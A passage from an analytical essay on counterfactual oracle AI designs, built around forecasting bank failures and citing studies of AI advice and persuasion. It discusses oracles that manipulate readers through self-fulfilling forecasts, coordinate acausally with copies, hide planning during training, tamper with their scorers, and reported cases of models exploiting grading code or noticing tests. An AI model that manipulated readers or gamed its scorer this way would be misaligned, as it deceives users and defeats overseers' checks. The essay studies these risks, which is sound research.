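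The weight also depends on the oracle's reputation. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026; DGP stands for "data-generating process"), participants looked at 160 images of people, judged how likely each person was to be over 21, and received AI recommendations. Participants who thought the AI ten points more accurate gave it about 0.034 more weight, and those who were ten points more confident in their own first judgement gave it about 0.028 less. Weight had no clear relationship with age or gender. These are differences between people, but if the same is true of one person over time, an oracle whose success raises its perceived accuracy from 50% to 90% would gain about 0.14 in weight, which would make earlier estimates of the reaction function out of date.

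Advice can influence even people who had no estimate of their own. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants could ask an AI for advice on up to six questions. Access to advice reduced the share of questions on which people withheld judgement by 16 percentage points and raised their confidence by 46 points, while the share of correct answers fell by 18 points. When participants were rewarded for accuracy, their confidence rose less, by about 36 points, but the other two effects did not change significantly. So a forecast may lead a depositor to act when she would otherwise have done nothing because she had no idea how safe the bank was. The weight of advice cannot measure this effect, because she had no first estimate.

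### Reacting to a forecast nobody has read

People may also react to the mere existence of a forecast. Besides the repeated game described earlier, *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* used a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. Box A held a dollar. Box B held three dollars if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. Participants did not know the prediction, but they knew that the contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes would always earn a dollar more than taking Box B alone.

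In a study of 601 people, between 42% and 45% of those who wrongly believed an AI had predicted their choice gave up a guaranteed dollar and took only Box B, compared with 15% of those who thought a random device had filled the box. In a separate study that used everyday stories instead of boxes, people made the equivalent choice in 27% of cases when an AI had supposedly predicted it, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when there was no prediction.

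This matters for the counterfactual oracle because erasure hides a forecast's content but not its existence. Depositors who see a blank may still guess what the oracle predicted and act on that guess. The effect might be smaller for depositors than for the experiment's participants, whose money depended directly on the prediction.

### From belief to action

People may not act on advice even when they like it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 572 participants entered a real lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they gave.

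In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found a large effect on donations. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more. The two studies differ in several ways, including the sum at stake, but the most obvious is that this AI was trying to change a decision and the other was discussing one. A reader could conclude from the other study that advice has no effect on behaviour, and from this one that it has a large effect.

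The donation study was the last of four experiments, which together included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the other three, people rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human, and rated the statement again. In the first two experiments, the AIs moved people's ratings about 14 points more than a conversation on a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8 points more. The AI's lead over human persuaders varied from 3 to nearly 10 points depending on the issue, so even a well-measured effect on one topic is a poor guide to the effect on another.

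The form of the message mattered as much as the persuader's skill. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about 50 words at a time, at the speed of a human typist, it lost 4.2 points and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people moved. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and people mostly couldn't tell. An oracle that prints only "30%" may therefore get a much weaker reaction than one that adds a page of reasons. This supports limiting an oracle to short answers, although the AI was still about as persuasive as the best humans when its messages were short.

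The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation decision was undetectable after about four and a half months. If a forecast is about something a year away, a reaction measured on the day people read it would often be far larger than the reaction that remains a year later. A bank run is an exception, because a single day of panic among depositors can ruin the bank.

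### Models that predict human choices

An oracle could also learn about readers from a model of human behaviour. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They used written records of 160 experiments, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, and held back a tenth of the participants for testing. *Nature* published the work as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

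Under the logarithmic rule, the model, Centaur, had an average penalty of 0.44 on the new participants, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with about 57% for the specialised models. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

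Centaur also did better in situations it had not seen in training. When the researchers changed the story around a familiar task, its penalty was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for the specialised model. On logical reasoning, which they had kept out of the training data, its penalty was 1.65, compared with 1.92 for Llama. A penalty of 1.65 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of only about 19% to the response a person chose.

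These results are encouraging, but the main tests were not quite like an oracle's task. The model saw what a person had already chosen in the same task before it predicted the next choice. An oracle would have no such history for a depositor reading the first forecast of a bank's failure. In a few tasks, Binz and colleagues also ran the model on its own outputs, which is closer to what an oracle would need, and its behaviour varied in much the same way as people's. In a set of economic games, the model predicted human choices correctly 64% of the time but those of an artificial player only 35% of the time, so a model of human choices may not help much if depositors leave their withdrawals to software.

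Critics have mostly attacked Centaur as a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, and that it would probably fit any sufficiently regular data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise examines the claim that matching human behaviour is a sign of matching human cognition. An oracle can predict familiar reactions without a mechanism of thought, but having one would be a reason to trust its predictions about unfamiliar ones, such as the reaction to a forecast that nobody has published.

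### Why average behaviour is not a reaction function

Knowing exactly how much readers respond on average would not be enough to predict what they do. Suppose every depositor starts out sure that the bank is safe and will withdraw her money if she comes to believe that the risk of failure is above 15%. The oracle publishes a forecast of 30%, and the average weight of advice is 0.4. If each depositor moves 40% of the way to the forecast, they all end up at 12% and nobody withdraws. If 40% of depositors accept the forecast completely and the rest ignore it, 40% withdraw. An experiment that reported only the average weight of advice would not show whether to expect a bank run.

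Depositors also watch one another. A person in an advice experiment usually decides alone, and her choice doesn't change what the next participant should do. A depositor may think the bank is sound and still withdraw because she expects others to, and when a forecast is public, she knows that everybody else has just read it too. A public forecast could therefore have a large effect on the crowd even if private experiments find only a small effect on each person.

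Operators can't tell from past forecasts whether their oracle influences anybody, even if the forecasts have been perfect for years. Suppose that in three groups of banks, 14%, 21% and 28% would fail if nobody read the forecast, and that depositors' reactions add 0.3 percentage points to the failure rate for each point in the forecast. The self-consistent forecasts are then 20%, 30% and 40%, and those are the shares that fail. The record would be exactly the same if depositors ignored the forecasts and those same shares would have failed anyway.

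Readers can also change how they react once they understand how the forecaster works. Zezulka and Genin imagine caseworkers in Graz who give training places to people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment. Statisticians who want more women to get places start labelling more women as moderate risks. Eventually the caseworkers notice that the scores have shifted, stop trusting them, and give the places to people with low scores instead, who are more often men. The statisticians had correctly predicted how the caseworkers would respond to the scores, but acting on that prediction changed the response. These statisticians were trying to influence the caseworkers, but readers might become just as suspicious of an honest oracle that adjusts its forecasts for how it expects them to react.

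### What study would measure it

To learn the reaction function, operators would have to vary the published forecast at random among similar banks and compare the results. Ordinary records are hard to interpret because the forecast is linked to the bank's condition, and randomising breaks that link. Erasure already withholds some forecasts at random, and the operators could extend it by sometimes publishing a slightly higher or lower number than they otherwise would. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) uses a small version of this idea. Its South Korean participants chose a pension portfolio, saw either a riskier or a more cautious AI recommendation, and could then revise their choice. Some also saw the reasons for the recommendation, so the researchers could separate the effect of the advice from the effect of its presentation.

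If the slope for bank failures is 0.3, forecasts of 25% and 35% lead to failure risks of 28.5% and 31.5%. A study would need about 3,700 banks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing a forecast of 30% with a blank would take only about 360 in each group, because the risks are further apart, but it wouldn't show the shape of the curve between them. Operators could learn faster by measuring withdrawals, which respond within days, and working out separately how withdrawals affect the bank. They would still have to choose banks whose depositors don't read the forecasts for the other banks.

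The study also raises an ethical problem. If only one forecast would be true once published, all the others are false, and some will frighten people into withdrawing money from sound banks. Telling depositors that the numbers are partly random would be more honest, but they might then react less than they would to a real forecast. Varying the forecasts only slightly, by no more than the oracle's own uncertainty, seems most defensible, though it requires the largest samples.

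Prediction is more promising for decisions about individuals. Zezulka and Genin point to a method by Kim and Perdomo that uses data from randomised trials to predict the results of many policies for many goals. An employment office, for example, has thousands of similar cases, and giving one person a training place rarely changes everybody else's prospects.

No experiment of this kind could cover an oracle that answers in free text. If the answer is a single probability, an operator could test a few forecasts and interpolate between them, but there is no sensible way to interpolate between two paragraphs. Even for numbers, interpolation can fail, since publishing the numbers on either side of Armstrong's SUPERINT forecast would not show how people react to the forecast itself.

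## Whether trained systems would keep to these designs

Even if operators knew exactly how readers react, they would still have to find out what their oracle had learned. Each design specifies which answers earn a reward. Training adjusts a neural network until its answers score well under that specification, but more than one way of choosing answers can earn the same scores, so the oracle may not have learned the specification itself.

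Armstrong presented the counterfactual and low-bandwidth designs in the post *Oracle paper*, and a reader asked whether he was just assuming that the AI would cooperate. Armstrong replied that designers give the oracle its reward function, so in theory they can define that function to cover a single episode. His reply does not explain what kind of system training with that reward would produce.

Paul Christiano made the same point after *Contest* (Armstrong, 2019) offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. He objected to arguments of the form "manipulation doesn't raise the reward, so the trained system won't manipulate", because they assume the system is already trying to get the reward. He wanted arguments about selection, which would show that some network has the desired property and that training will find that network. The proof that a counterfactual oracle does best by answering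 21% is the kind of argument he distrusted, because it assumes an oracle that maximises its expected reward.

### Different oracles with the same training record

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), Rubi Hudson, who later developed joint scoring, and Johannes Treutlein set out the kinds of oracle that could come from supervised training on old records. None of the records shows an answer affecting the event it was about, so they don't determine what the oracle will do when its answers have effects. Suppose depositors read none of the forecasts in the bank's records. Four different oracles would then all answer 21% in training and diverge after release:

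| What the oracle has learned to do | Its answer when depositors will read it |
|---|---|
| Predict what happens if nobody reads the answer | 21% |
| Report honestly what it expects to happen | 30% |
| Get the best expected score on this answer | 15% |
| Get the lowest total penalty over ten yearly answers | about 40% |

Far-sighted oracles could also differ from one another. One that had learned to maximise its total score for accuracy would steer people towards asking many easy questions in quick succession, while one that had learned to avoid errors would steer them towards asking nothing. Another might aim to look right in hindsight, and would make its forecast come true if it could influence the bank after giving it. It could not do this when trained on old records, so it would also score perfectly in training.

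Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to expect honest reporting. An honest oracle and a score-maximising one both have to work out how likely the event is, but the score-maximiser must then also calculate what to say. This extra calculation does not improve the score in training, so a simpler network would leave it out. However, an honest oracle may still have several true answers to choose from. If forecasts of 80% and 30% would each come true, a score-maximiser announces 80%, which has the lower expected penalty under squared error (0.16 against 0.21). An honest oracle has no preference between them, so an accident of its training may determine which it gives.

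An oracle also isn't safe merely because it makes predictions about an imaginary world. Someone asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight may pick the answer that impresses their friends, even though the question is about fiction. A far-sighted counterfactual oracle could likewise distort its forecast for the world where its answer is erased, to influence which questions people ask next.

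### Blindness to consequences

Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores every connection between its answer and the world it is predicting. Such an oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed, which leaves only one right answer and no incentive to manipulate anybody.

Some of these connections involve no influence. Suppose two copies of an oracle each forecast the failure of a different bank, and each bank's depositors read only the forecast for the other bank. Each bank's risk is then 21% plus 0.3 times the other copy's forecast. If each copy considers only what its own forecast causes, it takes the other forecast as given and reports the resulting risk, and both settle at 30%. But a copy might instead assume that the other will give the same answer, because both run the same program on the same kind of question. It then evaluates each possible forecast as if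 both copies were going to report it. The expected penalty has the same formula as for a single oracle that influences its own bank and is lowest at 15%, so both copies report 15%, although neither can affect the bank it is forecasting.

A myopic oracle, which cares only about its present answer, may still accept a slightly worse one as a sign that its copies are doing the same, which would make its own question easier. Decision theorists call this kind of reasoning acausal, and it can undo the benefits of myopia. Hudson and Treutlein therefore think the safest oracle would ignore both causal and acausal effects.

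They don't expect training to produce a counterfactual oracle by default, and they know of no way to make it more likely. An acausal reasoner gives the same answers as a causal one on old records, so training doesn't select against it. They find it plausible that ordinary training produces myopia, though nobody can guarantee it or test for it. Myopia might be nearly enough, because people tend to drop a plan when they read that it will end badly, so the forecasts that come true are mostly ones that look good to their readers. Bank runs are an exception, because each depositor may be right to withdraw once she expects the others to, even though all of them would be better off if nobody did.

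The oracle Byrnes hopes for, which doesn't know about itself, would also be consequence-blind. But removing one piece of knowledge from a capable model is hard, and the model might be able to work out what was removed just from knowing that machines can make predictions.

### Whether good predictors become goal-directed

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* leaves open which of the candidates training will find. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that training will tend to find a dangerous one, a consequentialist. A consequentialist here is a system that considers a wide range of actions and takes whichever best serves its objective, even if that means manipulating readers or hacking the computer it runs on.

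According to the argument, a predictor answering hard questions must make thousands of small decisions a second about which inputs to attend to, which calculations to run and when to stop. Training keeps the habits that improve its predictions, so these decisions come to work together to make it accurate. If the system later becomes able to get more computing power or influence its readers, it would naturally generalise by using those abilities to improve its accuracy too.

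A commenter replied that this argument misdescribes how developers build predictors. Let Pₘ be the distribution of cases that arise while people are using predictor m. Developers collect cases from Pₘ, hold them fixed, and look for a new predictor μ with a low average penalty L on those cases. The argument applies only if they look for a μ with a low average penalty on cases from P_μ, which μ helps bring about. The first method is stop-gradient training, and the second is direct scoring. When the cases are fixed, distorting an answer to influence the future only makes the present answer worse, so training weakens any part of the network that does this.

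The post's author answered that a system clever enough to recognise training would not distort its answers during it. Before becoming that clever, the system would only know how to predict, and afterwards it would hide what it was doing, so no difference would show up in training.

The commenter objected that the same argument would apply to a network that predicts well in training and then shows everybody a picture of a paperclip. That network would also have a perfect training record, but nobody expects training to produce one. The commenter argued that a network would have to plan clumsily before it could plan skilfully and hide its planning. A clumsy planner would sometimes mistake training for real use, and training would correct it. The network would learn to stop planning more easily than it would learn to hide it.

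The commenter seems to be right that fitting past data does not reward steering, which is also why Bengio and colleagues expect dangerous predictors to be rare. But the comparison with paperclips is slightly flawed, because showing paperclips doesn't help a network predict anything, while planning might. A network that forecasts what skilled people will do has to follow their plans. Neither side offered evidence from trained systems about whether this planning ability would ever start to serve a goal of the network's own, and the question remains open.

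Whether trained systems would keep to these designs may also depend on the training method. In the discussion below *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019), one commenter described an algorithm that replaces the network with a random one after each failure and leaves it unchanged after each success. Only networks that keep succeeding last long, so the algorithm favours networks that make their own later questions easier, even though it evaluates one answer at a time. The commenter later agreed that gradient descent does not work this way. Christiano said that most algorithms in common use are known to optimise roughly for one episode at a time.

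Evan Hubinger was less confident, because a far-sighted network might be simpler than a myopic one. If a system learns to plan several steps ahead within an episode, it may naturally generalise to planning past the episode's end, which is only an artificial boundary. Dai doubted that this would last in a counterfactual oracle. If small changes to the network can make it slightly less far-sighted, gradient descent will keep making them, since every sacrifice for a later episode worsens its performance in the present one.

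### What random erasures add

Erasing answers at random reduces the number of oracles that fit the training record. Christiano argued in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that a system can't behave well only in training if developers pick the training cases at random after it has answered and it cannot predict which ones they will pick. An oracle that says 15% to calm the depositors has to say 15% in erased episodes too, where 21% scores better, so training pushes the answer back towards 21%. Training on old records doesn't give this protection, because a date or an outdated name may reveal that the outcome is already fixed.

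Random erasure gives weaker protection against rare behaviour. Suppose an oracle gives a manipulative answer to one question in 10,000, and the operators erase one answer in 100. Training then includes one example of the manipulation per million questions, and people read 99 of every 100 manipulative answers. Random erasure also does nothing about manipulation that doesn't make answers less accurate, such as choosing the more manipulative of two equally accurate wordings.

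Evidence about current models shows why the draw has to be unpredictable. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that models often recognised when they were being tested, and that this made them less likely to act covertly. These models were agents carrying out tasks, not oracles. If oracles behaved similarly, any clue about which answers would go unread could make their training record misleading.

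The design also relies on an automatic scorer that the oracle cannot tamper with. Dai at first called the scorer secure because it only measures the distance between two numbers. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that a physical machine does the measuring and that the oracle might find a way to affect it. The discussion convinced Dai that an oracle with the right answers in training might be aiming for a low number in the scorer's memory, which it would overwrite if it could. Or it might be aiming to make its forecast match the register of bank failures, in which case it could alter the register. The operators need an oracle that treats the register as beyond its influence even if it has found a way to change it. Dai thought this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" for training to converge on.

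In June 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that models including OpenAI's o3 had exploited the code that scored their work. In one case, an agent found the answer the scorer had already computed and submitted it as its own. This is evidence that trained systems may exploit their scorers, but it does not show that a confined oracle could reach its scorer, because these agents had tools that an oracle would lack.

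### When there are several oracles

Even an oracle that has learned exactly what its designers intended can still make self-fulfilling forecasts when people also consult other oracles. Hudson and Treutlein imagine two AI companies that each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its own answer, but people would still read the other oracle's answer.

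The same thing can happen with the bank if two companies train counterfactual oracles on it and each makes its own random draws. When an erasure hides the first oracle's forecast, the depositors usually still see the second oracle's forecast, p₂, so the first oracle learns to predict a risk of 0.21 + 0.3p₂. The second oracle learns from the first in the same way. Their forecasts start at 21%, rise as they would under repeated retraining, and settle at the self-consistent answer of 30%, even though each company has followed the design. If the oracles instead treat their choices as linked, the calculation for the two copies applies again and both forecast 15%.

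The companies could use one shared random draw to decide when to hide both forecasts. Each oracle would then learn only from occasions when depositors see neither forecast.

| | Each oracle treats the other's answer as given | The oracles regard their answers as going together |
|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 30% | 15% |
| Shared draw | 21% | 21% |

But rival companies would have to agree on the draw, trust whoever runs it, and go without their forecasts at the same time. They would also have to decide who takes part, since trading programs and human analysts publish forecasts too. Hudson and Treutlein see no clear distinction between an oracle and any other system that makes predictions.

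If the companies draw erasures separately, they can score an oracle only when all the answers happen to be erased together. If each answer is erased one time in 100, this happens once in 10,000 questions for two oracles and once in a million for three. Hubinger faced this problem in the contest discussion, where he proposed that a person answer each question with the oracle's help on smaller subquestions. He suggested making joint erasures more common by raising the chance of erasure with each further subquestion. Dai replied that a person who gets no answers has to do all the work alone. The number of subquestions grows exponentially, so the person would run out of time, and the oracle would have no useful answer to predict.

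A shared draw also covers only the oracles that take part in it. A comment on *Oracle paper* considers answers that would lead readers to release or reward later oracles. An oracle can't change what earlier oracles said, but it may take its own choice to give such an answer as evidence that they did the same, and therefore that people are about to reward it. Training on single episodes would not remove this motive, because the oracle expects its reward within the present episode.

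Another remedy extends the ban on asking again after an erasure. If the forecast was for the next year, the operators ask no oracle anything for a year, so that no later answer can affect the event they are waiting for. Users could insure themselves against losing their forecasts, and the insurance should be cheap if erasures are rare. The time lost depends on how far ahead people want to forecast. Suppose the operators ask one question a week about the year ahead and erase one answer in 100. On average they ask questions for 100 weeks before each year of silence, so they are silent about a third of the time. If they erase one answer in 1,000, they are silent only 5% of the time, but they get one training case every 20 years. With daily forecasts of the next day and one erasure in 100, they would lose only about 1% of their days.

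A reader of *Oracle paper* suggested avoiding the silence by having the oracle assume that people will also ignore all its future answers. Armstrong answered that the oracle would then be predicting a world in which n erasures happen in a row, which has probability εⁿ. If the chance of each erasure is one in 100, the chance of three in a row is one in a million. The operator in that world would probably be very frustrated by then, and her frustrated behaviour would determine all the oracle's answers.

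### Harmful texts from the erased world

The questions people most want to ask may require a text instead of a number. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best questions for a counterfactual oracle asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Dai, whose questions were the most useful, suggested, for example, asking the oracle to predict the best posts that would appear on the AI Alignment Forum if nobody saw its answer. Researchers would get their own future work early, and the texts should be no more dangerous than what the researchers would have written anyway.

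Dai also warned that a harmful AI might arise in the erased world before the forecast period ends and take control of the reward or the text the oracle is trying to predict. An accurate oracle would then pass that AI's text on to readers in the world without erasure. This could happen even if the oracle had no bad motive. Erasure does not prevent it, because erasure stops people from reading the oracle's answer but does not affect who writes the text the oracle predicts.

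How much harm this could do depends on the question. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a harmful AI controls the outcome in the erased world. If the question is how likely the bank is to fail, that possibility can move the forecast only from 21% to between 20.8% and 21.8%. If the oracle picks a text at random, weighted by how likely each text is, there is a 1% chance that the whole text comes from the harmful AI. Asking for the single most likely text could be even worse. Human authors might write any of countless texts, each very improbable, so a text from the harmful AI with a probability of 1% could easily be the most likely one.

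Dai himself pointed out that a harmful AI in the erased world would have to work to influence a different world, one in which the erasure never happened. It would gain nothing in its own world by doing so, and it would choose to do so only if it made decisions in certain ways. This makes the scenario less likely, but the operators have no control over how such an AI would reason.

People who use oracles can control the questions they ask. They can ask for short answers and keep forecasts to a few minutes or days ahead, which leaves little time for a harmful AI to appear and take over. They can also keep the periods that different oracles forecast from overlapping. If the periods overlap, a harmful text could bring such an AI about sooner, within the period that an earlier oracle is forecasting, and the problem could spread backwards from one oracle to the next. But this rule works only if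 everyone with an oracle follows it, and it forbids the most valuable forecasts. Users can also shut the oracles down without reward if a takeover seems imminent. Dai thought that such oracles might still be the best option in some circumstances, depending on the probabilities.

### An experiment with known readers

Many of these disagreements are about what training produces, so experiments could help to settle them. The network that Armstrong and O'Rourke trained could not represent its readers, so it could not have learned to steer them. In a more informative experiment, a language model would make forecasts for simulated depositors, who would react according to a function the researchers had chosen. The model would see how these depositors had responded to other forecasters, which would give it enough information to work out the effect of its own forecasts. The researchers would train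 it only on erased cases and then check its answers in cases where the depositors read them.

Because the researchers know the reaction function, they don't have to wait for thousands of banks to fail. They can compare the model's answer directly with what each kind of oracle would say:

| What the model has learned to do | Slope 0.3 | Slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what happens if nobody reads the answer | 21% | 21% |
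| Report honestly what it expects to happen | 30% | 52.5% |
| Get the best expected score on this answer | 15% | 100% |

A model that always forecast 21% might not have learned how the depositors react to forecasts. The researchers could check this by asking it what the risk would be if another forecaster published 30%. If the model gave the right risk for each slope and still forecast 21% itself, it would have learned enough to steer the depositors but would not be steering them.

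After training, the researchers could add a line to some questions stating that depositors were certain to read the answer. If the model's answer then moved from 21% to 15%, that would show it had learned a distinction its designers did not intend. To test Christiano's argument, the researchers could train a second group of models on dated old records instead of random erasures. The argument implies that these models should depart from 21% more often. The researchers could also compare pairs of models that have separate draws with pairs that share draws, to see whether the models settle at 30%, 15% or 21%.

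A model that departed from 21% in such a simple setting would be strong evidence against relying on the design. Keeping to 21% would be weaker evidence for the design, because a more capable model might still depart from it. The researchers would therefore have to repeat the test as models improve.
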